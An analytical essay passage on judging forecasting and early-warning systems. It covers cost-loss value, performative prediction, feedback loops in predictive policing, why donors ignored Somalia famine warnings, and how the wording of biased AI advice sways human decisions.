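Past records also tend to be more complete than the data forecasters had at the time. Chadefaux and Schincariol (2025), in *Endogenous conflict and the limits of predictive optimization*, trained models on data up to the end of 2017, forecast each month of 2018, and then added a year of data at a time until 2024. To forecast February, a model used the recorded deaths for January. A real forecaster would often have to use older data. Teams in the VIEWS competition, for example, forecast July from data that ended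 in April. Mittermaier and colleagues built the same gap into their tests on earlier years. For their 2018 forecasts, they used no data from after October 2017. Their model for December 2018 forecast 14 months ahead, so they could train it only on situations up to August 2016, the last whose outcomes were known by October 2017.

Chadefaux and Schincariol, like von der Maase, found that past violence predicts almost as well on its own as with other data. Adding wealth, population, type of government and ethnic diversity cut the average error only from 0.572 to 0.571, on a logarithmic scale. The lack of a gap probably doesn't explain this, because the results were much the same for forecasts three and six months ahead. But the study covered only about 50 countries, each with at least 50 months of recorded deaths. That selection favours models based on past deaths, and a forecaster in 2018 could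 not have known exactly which countries would qualify.

A system can also do well in one place and badly in another. *Against Predictive Optimization* gives the example of the Public Safety Assessment, which US courts use to estimate the risk that defendants pose before trial. In some places, the base rate of violent reoffending is less than a tenth of the rate in the data used to build the tool. If 10% of people reoffend violently in the original data and 1% do so locally, a score that originally meant a 50% risk would mean about 8% locally, even if the warning signs were equally informative in both places. Courts that kept the old thresholds would detain too many people.

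Because most places are peaceful, a forecast that never predicts violence can score well even on a fair accuracy test. When Mittermaier and colleagues ranked their main model against five simple benchmarks in each country, a forecast of no deaths anywhere had an average CRPS rank of 2.08, well ahead of the model's 3.70. The model ranked ahead only in countries with violence.

### When the more accurate system is less useful

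Meteorologists have long measured usefulness with the cost–loss model, which *GenCast* (2023), a paper on an AI weather model, traces to work from 1952 and 1977. If protecting a district costs C and prevents a loss of L, doing nothing costs p × L on average, where p is the probability of the event. Acting is therefore cheaper when p exceeds the cost–loss ratio:

p > C/L

This is the threshold F/(F + M) from the first section. Here F equals C, and M equals L − C because a user who misses an event saves the cost of acting.

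The cost of using a system over many forecasts is C for every warning, right or wrong, plus L for every missed event. Suppose two systems each cover 1,000 district-months with 50 outbreaks, and an outbreak costs $200,000 if nobody has prepared for it:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct warnings | 25 | 45 |
| False alarms | 5 | 105 |
| Missed outbreaks | 25 | 5 |
| Forecasts that were right | 97% | 89% |
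| Precision | 83% | 30% |
| Total cost if each response costs $10,000 | $5.3 million | $2.5 million |
| Total cost if each response costs $100,000 | $8 million | $16 million |

System A is more accurate, but when responses are cheap it costs its users more than twice as much as System B. When responses are expensive, A costs less than B, and B costs more than having no system, which would cost $10 million. The two systems cost the same when a response costs a sixth of the loss, or about $33,000.

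Relative economic value puts such results on a common scale by dividing a system's saving by the saving from perfect forecasts. Both savings are measured against the cheaper of two policies, always acting or never acting. When each response costs $10,000, either policy costs $10 million, and acting on perfect forecasts would cost $0.5 million. A's value is therefore (10 − 5.3)/(10 − 0.5), or 49%, and B's is 79%. CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research centre, explains that a forecast's value peaks for users whose cost–loss ratio equals the base rate, as it does here.

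The value of a real forecast also depends on who uses it. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) compares a single forecast with an ensemble that shows a range of outcomes. For unusually high and low temperatures ten days ahead, the ensemble's peak value was 0.26 to 0.27, against 0.04 to 0.05 for the single forecast. But at such long lead times, the ensemble mostly helped users with cheap precautions. For unusual warmth, the single forecast still had a small value for users whose precautions cost more than about 30% of the loss.

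The cost–loss model assumes that people act on warnings. Roulston and Smith, in *The boy who cried wolf*, add a compliance rate, the chance that users respond. If users in the example above responded to all of System A's warnings but only 60% of B's, the cost of using B when each response costs $10,000 would rise from $2.5 million to $5.5 million, slightly more than the cost of using A. Testing the systems without their users could therefore lead to choosing the wrong one.

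### Scoring a forecast by how it would divide supplies

Gerding, Reich and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts with allocation scoring rules*, apply similar reasoning to a health agency that must divide a limited supply among several places. They take a forecast of need in each place and find the division that would leave the least unmet need on average if the forecast were right. This division gives every place the same chance of having enough. Otherwise, moving a unit to the place with the greater risk of a shortage would help more than it hurt. Once the actual needs are known, the score is

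allocation score = total unmet need − unmet need that perfect foresight could not have avoided

In one example, an agency has 10 units to divide between two places, and a forecast puts their average needs at 1 and 4. Given the shape of the forecast, the best division is 2 and 8. The places turn out to need 1 and 10, so the second is 2 units short. Total need was 11, so a shortage of 1 was unavoidable, and the score is 2 − 1 = 1. A forecast of 2 and 8 would have led to the same division and the same score. The score tests whether a forecast gets the relative needs of different places right, even if it gets the overall level wrong.

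Gerding and colleagues applied the score to forecasts of US hospital admissions for COVID-19, which teams had submitted in advance. They imagined an agency with 15,000 units of a resource that each new patient would need. The table shows selected results for 3 January 2022, near the peak of the Omicron wave, and average results over 13 weeks. Lower scores are better.

| Forecast or rule | Weighted interval score, 3 January | Allocation score, 3 January | Average allocation score, 13 weeks |
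|---|---|---|---|
| CU-select | 133 | 669 | 502 |
| Division by population | None | 865 | 464 |
| Ensemble | 159 | 873 | 389 |
| USC-SI_kJalpha | 91 | 995 | 1,473 |
| JHUAPL-Bucky | 102 | 1,358 | 643 |

Bucky's forecasts for 3 January were closer to the actual numbers than CU-select's, but following them would have caused twice as much avoidable unmet need. An agency that used Bucky would have sent too much to states such as Pennsylvania and Michigan, and too little to Florida and California. CU-select's forecasts were generally too low, but they were more accurate about the states' relative needs. Over the 13 weeks, no individual model beat the rule of dividing supplies among states by population, though the ensemble did.

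The teams did not know their forecasts would be scored this way. Gerding and colleagues show that scoring teams by a rule they weren't told about in advance is "improper", meaning it doesn't reliably reward them for reporting what they believe. They suggest announcing the rule beforehand and asking teams to submit their preferred allocations too. The method also assumes that supplies meet a need without changing it, so it suits hospital beds and ventilators but not vaccines, which reduce the number of people who fall ill.

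### When a successful response looks like a false alarm

People usually respond to a warning of conflict or disease by trying to prevent it, and if they succeed, the warning counts as a false alarm.

Suppose 100 districts would see violence if nobody responded to warnings. A system issues 100 warnings and correctly identifies 60 of these districts, so its precision and recall are both 60%. Now suppose aid agencies and mediators respond to half of the warnings and prevent violence in 20 districts. Only 40 of the 100 warnings come true, and violence occurs in 80 districts. The system's measured precision falls to 40% and its recall to 50%, although its forecasts are the same. If responses had prevented violence in all 60 districts, both figures would be zero.

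This problem also gives bad forecasters an excuse. When a warning doesn't come true, they can claim that it prevented the event, and the record of events alone can't show whether they are right, because nobody saw what would have happened without the warning.

### Performative prediction

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. In one example, a bank decides that a borrower is likely to default and charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Other predictions can make the predicted outcome less likely, as when a forecast of heavy traffic persuades drivers to take another route.

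The economist Oskar Morgenstern thought that accurate economic forecasts were impossible because people react to them. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) describes how later scholars replied that a forecaster could find a prediction that comes true after people react to it, as long as the outcome changes smoothly with the prediction. Suppose a district has a 60% chance of violence if the published forecast is zero, and the response to each extra percentage point in the forecast lowers that chance by half a point. Publishing 60% would make the forecast wrong by reducing the chance to 30%, whereas publishing 40% would reduce the chance to 40%, matching the forecast.

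But the accurate forecast of 40% leaves the district in more danger than the inaccurate one of 60%. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proved that forecasters can always predict social events accurately and efficiently, no matter how the predictions affect those events, but showed that such predictions are often undesirable.

Many developers deal with changing conditions by retraining their models on new data. In the example, if a model first forecast a 60% chance of violence, violence would occur 30% of the time, and retraining would lower the forecast to 30%. Violence would then rise to 45%, and later forecasts would move to 45%, then 37.5%, and eventually 40%. Perdomo and colleagues call a model stable if it is the best one for the conditions that it creates. They proved that retraining leads to a stable model if changes in the model have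 a small enough effect on outcomes and the measure of error meets certain mathematical conditions. Otherwise, the model may keep changing each time it is retrained.

Alert thresholds can cause this problem. Suppose agencies respond only to forecasts above 50%, and a response cuts the chance of violence from 60% to 20%. If the model forecasts 60%, agencies respond and the chance falls to 20%. The retrained model then forecasts 20%, nobody responds, and the chance returns to 60%. No forecast can be accurate, because the chance of violence is 20% after any forecast above 50% and 60% after any other forecast.

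Choosing at random among several models can produce stability even in such cases. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) describes a proof by Farina and Perdomo that many ordinary methods of continual learning achieve this. In the example, the system could issue forecasts just above 50% a quarter of the time and just below 50% otherwise. Violence would then occur half the time, so the forecasts would be about right on average, but agencies would respond to the same danger only a quarter of the time.

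A stable model doesn't necessarily have the lowest possible error either. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a biased coin, but the same numbers can describe a protest that publicity makes more likely. Suppose the chance of the protest is 70% plus a tenth of the amount by which the published forecast exceeds 50%. A forecast of 72.2% would match the real chance. A forecast of 75% would raise the real chance only to 72.5%, so it would be slightly too high. Yet its expected error, measured by the Brier score, would be lower, at 0.2000 against 0.2006, because the protest would be closer to certain and so easier to predict. A system that optimised only for this score could therefore improve it by encouraging unrest.

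### When armed groups adapt

People in a conflict may also respond to forecasts for their own reasons. Chadefaux and Schincariol suggest that rebels could move to avoid detection, governments could use more force to pre-empt predicted unrest, and aid agencies could cause resentment by concentrating on predicted hotspots. A forecast that was accurate when published could become misleading once people acted on it.

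One proposal, "anti-optimization", is to choose forecasting methods that are less likely to disturb the conflict. Models based only on past violence have two advantages for this purpose. Governments can misreport economic figures more easily than they can hide many deaths. A record of deaths also doesn't point to a particular policy, while a model based on poverty seems to support economic aid. But armed groups could still stage attacks or suppress reports if they thought recorded violence would bring intervention.

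These arguments are plausible, but Chadefaux and Schincariol's test doesn't measure how often anyone adapts to a forecast. Their second advantage also has a drawback. A forecast that offers little guidance may disturb events less because it is less useful to the people who want to prevent violence.

### When a response creates the evidence

In policing, acting on a forecast can make it look more accurate than it is. Police record more crime where they patrol more, so if they patrol a neighbourhood because of a forecast, the extra crime they record can appear to confirm it.

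Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, studied this with drug crime in Oakland, California. They used an algorithm published by the company PredPol that predicts crime from the time, place and type of past crimes. For comparison, they estimated where drug users lived by combining a national health survey with a simulated population that matched the city's demographics. Drug use was spread fairly evenly across Oakland, but police had made about 200 times more drug arrests in two mostly non-white, low-income areas than elsewhere.

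Lum and Isaac ran the algorithm on police records for every day of 2011. It would have targeted Black people at about twice the rate of white people, although the two groups' estimated drug use was similar. They then assumed that police would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and fed the extra crimes back into the data. The algorithm increasingly predicted that crime would be concentrated in the places it had already targeted.

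The study was a simulation, and the 20% was an assumption. The Markup (2021) points out that the study did not use PredPol's actual predictions. Critics also objected that PredPol did not forecast drug crime and that people don't always take drugs at home. *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the human rights research group HRDAG, explains that the study used drug crime because health surveys offered an independent comparison. About 65% of the recorded incidents were for possession, which HRDAG considered more likely than dealing to happen near home. The feedback result doesn't depend on where drug users live, because extra records from targeted areas would distort even data that was representative at first.

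*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) explains the feedback with coloured balls in an urn. Red balls stand for recorded crimes in one area and black balls for recorded crimes in another. Each day, an officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the area of that colour. If the patrol finds a crime, the officer adds another ball of the same colour, which makes later patrols of that area more likely and so leads to more recorded crimes there.

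If patrols find crime 10% of the time in one area and 11% in the other, the model eventually sends all of them to the second area. If both areas have the same rate, the long-run split depends on the initial records and chance. Ensign and colleagues used drug-use estimates for the two Oakland areas with the most recorded incidents to calculate that 56.7% of patrols should go to one of them, but the model sent 100% there. Including crimes that residents reported reduced the distortion but did not remove it.

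Ensign and colleagues propose discarding some of the records. If 90% of patrols go to one area, the system ignores 90% of the crimes discovered there and 10% of those discovered in the other. The chance that a crime is both discovered and kept is then proportional to 0.9 × 0.1 in the first area and 0.1 × 0.9 in the second, so the extra patrols no longer inflate the first area's share of the records. In simulations, this brought PredPol's forecasts close to the correct shares, though they still fluctuated. The method assumes that patrols find crime at its true rate wherever they go, which Ensign and colleagues accept may be false.

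*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026), which simulated Baltimore, also found feedback, both with PredPol and with simpler maps of crime hotspots. Bias grew faster with PredPol, but on average PredPol was fairer and more accurate. The racial pattern was different from the earlier one. When the simulation used all types of crime, patrols drifted mostly towards white neighbourhoods, especially downtown. The direction of the bias therefore depends on the city and the records.

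Disease surveillance could have a similar problem if a ministry sends more tests to districts with high forecasts and finds more cases there. The response might also prevent some cases, so measured precision could be too high or too low.

### Ways to separate the forecast from its effects

The most direct way to test such a system is to withhold some warnings at random, so that a warning is issued in some cases and not in others under the same conditions. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) explains that ordinary records often can't show whether the conditions or the forecast affected the outcome, because a model usually gives the same forecast whenever conditions are the same.

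Suppose a system identifies 200 dangerous districts, and the agency that runs it publishes warnings for a random 100. If violence follows in 40 of those districts and in 60 of the others, the system's precision without a response is about 60%, and publishing the 100 warnings prevented about 20 cases of violence, with a margin of error of about 14 either way. The test raises a serious ethical problem because about 20 more districts suffered violence than if the agency had warned them all, and the people who live there probably never agreed to take part. Warnings may also leak, and violence may spread from one group of districts to the other.

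Withholding warnings at random is easier to justify for frequent, less harmful events, such as malicious emails, which are also numerous enough to give a precise result. For famine or war, it might be acceptable if an agency couldn't respond to every warning anyway. An agency could also randomise only forecasts close to its threshold, where it expects acting and waiting to turn out about equally well, but the results might not apply to more serious cases.

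Staggered release gives everyone the warnings eventually, but at different times. For example, if PAHO had randomly chosen the order in which it trained countries to use EIOS, it could have compared those already trained with those still waiting. This is fairer than permanently excluding some countries, but people can still be harmed while they wait. The comparison also ends when the last group joins, which may be too soon to learn much about rare events.

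A simpler step is to record what people did after each warning, including when they did nothing. This doesn't require withholding warnings, but comparing cases where people responded with cases where they didn't can be badly misleading if they respond to the most dangerous ones. Suppose agencies respond to 50 warnings where the risk of violence is 90% and reduce it to 50%, but ignore another 50 where the risk is 30%. They prevent 20 cases of violence, yet violence is still more common where they responded. Researchers can adjust for the original forecasts, but not for private information that influenced the agencies. The records also take staff time to keep, and a leak could expose confidential negotiations or endanger aid workers.

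An alert threshold can provide a fairer comparison without withholding alerts that would normally be sent. If agencies receive alerts only above 25%, districts at 24% and 26% face almost the same risk, but only the second gets an alert. Comparing what happens in such districts shows the effect of alerts near the threshold, provided the agencies can't see the probabilities themselves and nobody adjusts a forecast to move it above the threshold.

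Forecasters can also state what they expect if nobody responds. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) distinguishes outcomes with a system in use from outcomes without it. A forecast that assumes no response still means the same thing after people act on it, but it may look inaccurate when compared with what happens. It also needs a clear definition of "no response", since a district may already have peacekeepers or a vaccination programme. Forecasters could estimate the risk from records that predate the system, but those become less relevant over time. To check the forecasts against current events, they would still need some cases where nobody responded, ideally chosen at random.

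## What do decision-makers do with a forecast that recommends nothing?

Forecasters warned of famine in Somalia for almost a year before it began in 2011, but donors did little until then. In August 2010 FEWS NET, a US-funded famine warning network, predicted that La Niña, a periodic cooling of the Pacific Ocean, would bring poor rains. Its warnings soon grew more serious. *USAID Saw It Coming, but Fighting Famine Is Still Not Easy* (Center for Global Development, 2011) quotes one in which FEWS NET expected herders in southern and central Somalia, where little aid was likely to arrive, to run extremely short of food.

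*Famine Early Warning and Early Action* (Bailey, 2012) counts 78 bulletins and more than 50 briefings from FEWS NET and a UN monitoring unit in the months up to July 2011. FEWS NET's *When early warning is not enough* (2012) dates a specific warning of famine to March 2011. The spring rains then failed, and on 20 July the UN declared a famine in two regions of Somalia.

By that day, donors had given $309 million to the UN's appeal for Somalia. Over the next month they gave more than in the previous seven, bringing the total to $625 million. Tens of thousands of people had already died, and the famine eventually killed about 258,000.

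A few donors acted sooner. Australia gave $3 million to a UN fund for Somalia in March 2011, according to *The Australian response*, a review by the Australian foreign ministry, DFAT. ENN, a network of nutrition specialists, reports that some donors' regional staff also acted early, but that funding rose sharply only after heavy media coverage in June and July and the declaration of famine.

The lack of a recommendation can't explain much of this delay. One warning on Bailey's list called for substantial assistance and large-scale contingency planning, which comes close to a recommendation. Aid workers also knew of measures that would help, such as giving families cash or buying livestock from herders before the animals weakened and lost value.

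### Why donors waited

Bailey's explanation draws on interviews with 30 people from donors, aid agencies and warning systems. Donor officials answer to taxpayers for the money they spend. If they fund early action and no crisis follows, the waste is easy to trace to them. One aid worker said that asking officials for this funding meant asking them "to put their jobs on the line". If they wait and a crisis follows, they share the blame with every other donor that waited. They also get little credit for preventing a famine, because people don't notice that one was prevented.

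Early action can be worth its cost even when a crisis is far from certain. Bailey cites a study for the British government, which estimated that a single emergency response to drought in Wajir, Kenya, would cost $257 million and early action $85 million. If early action removes the need for the emergency response, the cost–loss rule favours it whenever the chance of a crisis is above 85/257, or 33%. In southern Ethiopia, where the estimated costs were $1,614 million and $209 million, the threshold is only 13%. Counting the lives at stake would lower both thresholds.

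An official's personal threshold may be much higher. Suppose the official for Wajir expects a needless response to do three times as much damage to their career as a late one. They will then wait until the chance of a crisis passes 75%, by the formula F/(F + M). At 50%, acting would be better for the aid budget but worse for the official's career. A better forecast would remove that conflict only if it made the forecaster nearly certain, which usually happens late.

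Donors also doubted the warnings because FEWS NET mostly reported on rainfall, food prices and numbers of people at risk, while donors wanted to know how many people would die or become malnourished. One donor told Bailey that a February 2011 warning about the coming rains was "not useful to unlock resources". Bailey wants forecasters to predict deaths and malnutrition, but accepts that this is difficult. The alternative is to wait until surveys can measure them, by which time people are already starving.

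Some forecasters may have added to the doubt by softening their warnings. Simon Mason, who reviewed several early warning systems, told Third World Resurgence that forecasters were reluctant to issue strong warnings even when their models showed a high chance of extreme weather. His review did not include FEWS NET's forecasts for the region, and a FEWS NET analyst denied that the network had softened them.

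Years of earlier alarms had also made the warnings less striking. DW describes FEWS NET's maps from late 2010, on which the red areas that marked an emergency kept growing. But malnutrition in much of Somalia was always above the emergency level, and a humanitarian worker told Bailey that "the map of Somalia is painted red every year". The earlier alarms weren't necessarily false, but because the map was red every year, decision-makers couldn't tell from the colour which year would be catastrophic.

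Inside aid agencies, it was often unclear who had to decide. Staff in the region emailed warnings to headquarters and felt they had done their part. Some headquarters had no clear decision-maker and kept no record of whether anyone had made a decision. At one agency, local staff were slow to raise the alarm because they thought an emergency response would push them over budget. The agency had arrangements to prevent this, but the staff didn't know about them.

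Bailey considers politics the most important cause. The Islamist group al Shabaab controlled the famine areas, and aid workers risked up to 15 years in an American prison if their supplies reached it. Funding for the region fell by half between 2008 and 2011, mainly because the United States cut its aid. In Ethiopia, donors responded slowly to a food crisis in 2000 but much faster to one in 2003, when the country had become an important partner in the US war on terror. Ethiopia's border war with Eritrea had also frustrated donors in 2000, so the alliance may not explain the whole difference.

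FEWS NET concluded that preventable food emergencies would continue, however good the warnings, unless donors had incentives to act early. It had an obvious interest in blaming something other than its forecasts, but the funding record supports its conclusion, and the pattern has continued. allAfrica's *El Niño Adds New Hunger Hotspots* (2026) reports that Sudan, South Sudan, Somalia, Yemen and parts of Nigeria have repeatedly been in the highest category of two UN agencies' list of hunger hotspots since 2022. Over the same period, funding for food aid in those places fell by 62%, to $2.0 billion in 2025.

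FEWS NET's forecasts have been more useful to people who had already decided to act. When USAID was organising food airdrops into Sudan's Nuba Mountains in 2024, it used the network's data to choose which towns and counties to supply. Money, aircraft and authority were already in place, so the main decision left was where to send the food, which officials can work out from a forecast.

### When FEWS NET went offline

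A warning can embarrass a government that fails to act on it, even if the warning recommends no action. This matters for FEWS NET because the government that funds it is also one of the largest donors.

On 27 January 2025 USAID ordered the contractor that managed FEWS NET to stop work, and the website went offline two days later, according to Eco-Business' *Global hunger monitor faces ‘large gap’ after US aid cuts*. The order was part of the Trump administration's freeze on foreign aid. The interruption lasted six months, according to NPR's *Whatever happened to the U.S. famine alert system that Trump shut down* (2026), though FEWS NET called it a brief pause when it relaunched its site. Devex's *FEWS NET, once USAID’s flagship famine warning system, is back online* reported that the State Department would take over managing the system.

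In the summer of 2026, FEWS NET stopped updating its reports on Somalia and left Somalia, Afghanistan and Yemen out of a regular outlook on food needs. The US administration had cut aid to all three countries. Jeremy Konyndyk, a former USAID official who now leads the charity Refugees International, told NPR that continued reporting would have documented the damage from those cuts. The State Department said coverage had always varied with need, access, cost and policy priorities. On 31 August it said reporting on the three countries would resume in September.

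Konyndyk was guessing at the administration's motives, but whatever they were, a reader may take a blank space on a map of warnings to mean that there is no danger. Konyndyk noticed the gap while flying to Somalia, where about 6.5 million people were short of food, but someone who knew less about the country might have missed it.

### The first alerts about COVID-19

HealthMap, an automated system at Boston Children's Hospital, published an alert about unidentified pneumonia in Wuhan at 11:12 p.m. on 30 December 2019. ProMED, a network of volunteer disease experts, sent a more detailed report about half an hour later. Its deputy editor, Marjorie Pollack, had begun work on it four hours before HealthMap's alert, after a contact emailed her about a post on a Chinese forum. BlueDot, a Canadian company, issued its alert the next day, according to the Hoover Institution (2021).

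Associated Press' *Can AI flag disease outbreaks faster than humans* reports that HealthMap's automated system flagged the Wuhan outbreak slightly before humans did. But HealthMap rated its seriousness only 3 out of 5, and its staff took days to realise how important it was. ProMED's *Undiagnosed pneumonia* (2019) gave readers more detail. It reported that a Chinese journalist had called Wuhan's health hotline, where staff confirmed that a leaked notice about the cases was genuine but couldn't say what kind of pneumonia it was. ProMED asked its readers for further information.

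The half-hour between the two alerts made little difference, because most governments took weeks to respond. *The relationship between time to a high COVID-19 response level and timing* records when 148 governments introduced their first measures. Six did so before 13 January 2020, when Thailand reported the first case outside China. Another 74 followed by 12 February, 45 more by 11 March and the other 23 by 22 March. The study defined a response as any score above zero on an index of how strict the measures were, so even mild measures counted.

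The WHO's emergency committee met on 22 January but did not declare an international emergency until eight days later. An independent panel that reviewed the pandemic called February 2020 "a lost month", according to Cyprus Mail's *WHO seeks greater powers to prevent future pandemics* (2021). By then, 80 of the 148 governments had acted or were about to, but the panel thought few had done enough. D+C reports that the panel found most governments waited because they neither understood the threat nor knew what to do.

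Clearer advice would have helped only if it was good. The WHO committee declined to endorse restrictions on international travel, so a government that followed the WHO closely would not have adopted a measure that the panel later believed would have slowed the virus.

The panel also knew that a pandemic had followed, while officials in the first days of January had a few reports of pneumonia with no known cause. Most alerts of that kind don't lead to a pandemic. Associated Press compares automated disease alerts to car alarms, which go off easily and which people sometimes ignore. Ignoring most alerts is sensible, but officials then need a way to recognise the serious ones. HealthMap's system rated the pneumonia alert as average, and people worked out that it was serious. Fortune (2020) notes that all such systems still depended on people to look into each case.

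### The market that intelligence analysts ignored

From 2010, US intelligence agencies ran an internal prediction market on a classified network. Traders in a prediction market buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens. For example, a contract might pay $1 if North Korea tests a nuclear weapon by a certain date. If it sells for $0.60, the traders collectively put the chance of a test at about 60%. The agencies' market used points instead of money to avoid conflicts of interest. About 4,300 people made roughly 190,000 forecasts on it.

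Very few of the prediction market's forecasts reached a policymaker. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) reports an insider's estimate that 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports cited the market before its funding ran out in 2020.

The market seemed to be more accurate than the reports that did not use it. In *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, Stastny and Lehner (2018) took 99 forecasts from 41 intelligence reports and posted the same questions on the market. Because the reports used words such as "likely", experienced analysts had to translate them into probabilities before the forecasts could be compared. Some of the reports' apparent error could therefore have come from the translation.

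*Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market* (2019) raises further doubts. The market's forecasters had volunteered, so they may have been unusually good at forecasting. They could also update their estimates and learn from their results, while analysts who write reports often work to a deadline and move on. These objections weaken the claim that a market is a better method than a report. They matter less to a policymaker, who could have benefited from the more accurate forecasts regardless of why they were more accurate.

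IARPA, which had helped set up the market, ran a separate programme that collected probabilities directly from volunteers and gave more weight to the volunteers with the best records. The programme's forecasts were more accurate than the market's, but none of the people Samotin and colleagues interviewed knew of any attempt to use them in a finished intelligence report.

Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 national security professionals to find out why:

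| Obstacle | Share who raised it | Typical complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Bureaucratic politics | 60% | No office had the job of putting the forecasts to use, and analysts gained nothing by citing them |
| Lack of interest | 56% | Policymakers didn't see how a probability should affect their decisions |
| Doubts about accuracy | 48% | Few people knew the market's record |
| Difficulty of use | 8% | Analysts had no time to try a new tool |
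| Unclear methods | 8% | People distrusted numbers that came without reasons |

No agency took on the market permanently, and one interviewee's explanation was that responsibility for it was shared too widely. The National Intelligence Council, which writes assessments for the whole intelligence community, took it over and then handed it back to IARPA. IARPA decided that its job was to develop new methods, not to run them.

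Some analysts had reasons to avoid the market. It gave junior and senior analysts' forecasts equal weight, which threatened people who had built careers on their expertise, and it recorded who had been wrong. One analyst thought the people who used it were bored and didn't have real jobs.

An interviewee argued that big foreign policy decisions rarely depend on whether the chance of something is 20% or 40%. That may be true when nobody has worked out what probability would justify acting. In Wajir, where early action is worthwhile above 33%, the difference between 20% and 40% would determine whether to act. The forecasts may have seemed useless partly because few policymakers had a threshold to compare them with. EMBERS's analysts were in a better position because they could adjust the system's balance of errors to suit their own work.

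The interviews are a limited guide to causes because most participants had worked with forecasting projects or knew the researchers. The main question was how to make new forecasting initiatives permanent, which invites answers about offices and budgets. The researchers also counted an answer as mentioning an obstacle if any one of them saw a connection. The figures for difficulty and unclear methods may be low partly because few people had tried the market. When asked what should accompany a forecast in a report, most interviewees wanted an explanation of the method.

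Many of those who complained about a lack of interest thought one senior supporter could have fixed it. If an under-secretary had asked to see the market's estimate in every report, analysts would have supplied it. Sixty per cent of interviewees wanted to require analysts to mention such forecasts and explain any disagreement with them. Others thought a requirement would encourage people to tick a box without thinking about the forecast.

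### How Chicago's police filled the gap

When nobody says what a forecast is for, people may still act on it. On 26 March 2013 the Chicago Police Department put 426 people on its Strategic Subjects List, which was meant to identify those most likely to be involved in gun violence. The department sent their names to district commanders, who had to decide how to respond.

For the first version, researchers at the Illinois Institute of Technology built a simple model that counted how many of a person's past co-arrestees had later become homicide victims. It also counted victims who had been arrested with one of those co-arrestees. More links, and more recent ones, meant a higher score. The model estimated who was likely to be killed, but the list did not distinguish potential victims from people who might shoot someone.

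*Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) evaluated the pilot for RAND. Headquarters had encouraged commanders to use the city's existing gang programmes but otherwise let them decide how to respond. The evaluators watched 48 presentations at meetings where commanders had to account for their work. Nobody mentioned the list in 33 of the presentations, and only nine included any guidance about it. Some of that guidance was to find ways to detain people on the list for longer.

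Most districts settled on "contact". Seven of the 22 sent officers to look for people on the list at home or in other places they might be. Ten told officers to approach people on the list if they noticed them, and five did some of each. One district also sent letters telling people they were in danger, and brought a representative of a charity that arranged services for former offenders. No other district offered a formal programme of this kind.

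The evaluators then compared people on the list with others who had similar arrest records, ages and risk scores:

| Outcome over the following year | Effect of being on the list |
|---|---|
| Recorded contact with police | About 50% more likely |
| Being shot or murdered | No clear difference |
| Being arrested for any offence | No clear difference |
| Being arrested for a shooting | 2.88 times as likely |

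The last figure is based on nine people from the list and five from the comparison group. The study's standard error gives a 95% range of about 1.2 to 6.7 times, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

The extra contact with police did not explain these arrests. Police told the evaluators that after a shooting, they looked through the list for possible suspects, although it was a list of people in danger and nobody had recommended using it that way. Another possible explanation is that headquarters, which had used its own intelligence to decide who went on the list, may have picked people whom it already suspected of violence. The evaluators could match people only on what was in the records.

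Chicago's murder rate was already falling when the pilot began, and the list had no detectable effect on it. Only three of the 405 people murdered in the city over the next year were on the list, so even perfect protection for everyone on it would have prevented less than 1% of the murders. The pilot can't show whether a better list with a proper plan would have worked.

How headquarters presents such a risk could also affect what officers do. People on the list were 233 times as likely to be murdered as the average Chicagoan with no criminal record, yet 423 of the 426 survived the year. An officer who hears only the first figure will probably think the danger is much greater than it is.

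### Does a recommendation change what people decide?

The Chicago pilot can't separate the effect of the forecast from the effect of leaving the response open, because no commanders received the same list with a recommendation. An experiment can separate these effects. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) asked 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts to respond to calls to an imaginary crisis hotline. Each read eight summaries about men in mental health emergencies and chose whether to send medical help or call the police. The instructions were to call the police only if the man might turn violent.

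The researchers randomly varied whether each man was Black or white, and whether the summary mentioned that he was Muslim. One group of participants got no AI advice. The others saw output from a language model, and for some of them the model was biased and suggested the police much more often for Black and Muslim men. Some participants received the output as a recommendation, such as "our model thinks you should call for police help". Others saw a flag that the call carried a risk of violence, or no flag if the model would have suggested medical help.

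The table gives odds ratios. A figure above 1 means that participants were more likely to call the police for the first group of men than for the second.

| Participants and comparison | No AI | Biased recommendation | Biased flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians: Black vs white men | 0.84 | 1.54 | 1.12 |
| Clinicians: Muslim men vs men of unstated religion | 0.85 | 1.49 | 0.79 |
| Non-experts: Black vs white men | 1.10 | 1.55 | 1.02 |
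| Non-experts: Muslim men vs men of unstated religion | 0.73 | 1.72 | 0.83 |

Only the four results for biased recommendations were statistically significant. An odds ratio of 1.54 means that if clinicians would call the police on 40% of white men, they would call them on about 51% of Black men in the same situation. Medical training gave little or no protection against the biased recommendations.

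This is an example of automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output even when there is good reason to question it. It can also lead people to overlook a danger because the computer hasn't flagged it. Adam and colleagues cite earlier research in which experts rated AI advice lower than non-experts did but made about as many errors when the advice was wrong. Explaining how a model works has not solved the problem and may sometimes make mistakes harder to spot.

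Among clinicians shown flags, the odds ratio for Black men was 1.12, with a 95% range of 0.76 to 1.65. That range includes the 1.54 found with recommendations, so this result alone can't rule out a similar bias with flags.

Stronger evidence comes from how often participants did what the model suggested. A biased recommendation to call the police multiplied clinicians' odds of doing so by 2.82 (range 1.81 to 4.40), while a biased flag multiplied them by 0.87 (range 0.57 to 1.33). These ranges don't overlap, and neither do those for non-experts. The instructions reserved the police for men who might be violent, so a flag for violence pointed to the same choice as a recommendation to call them, yet the wording made a large difference.

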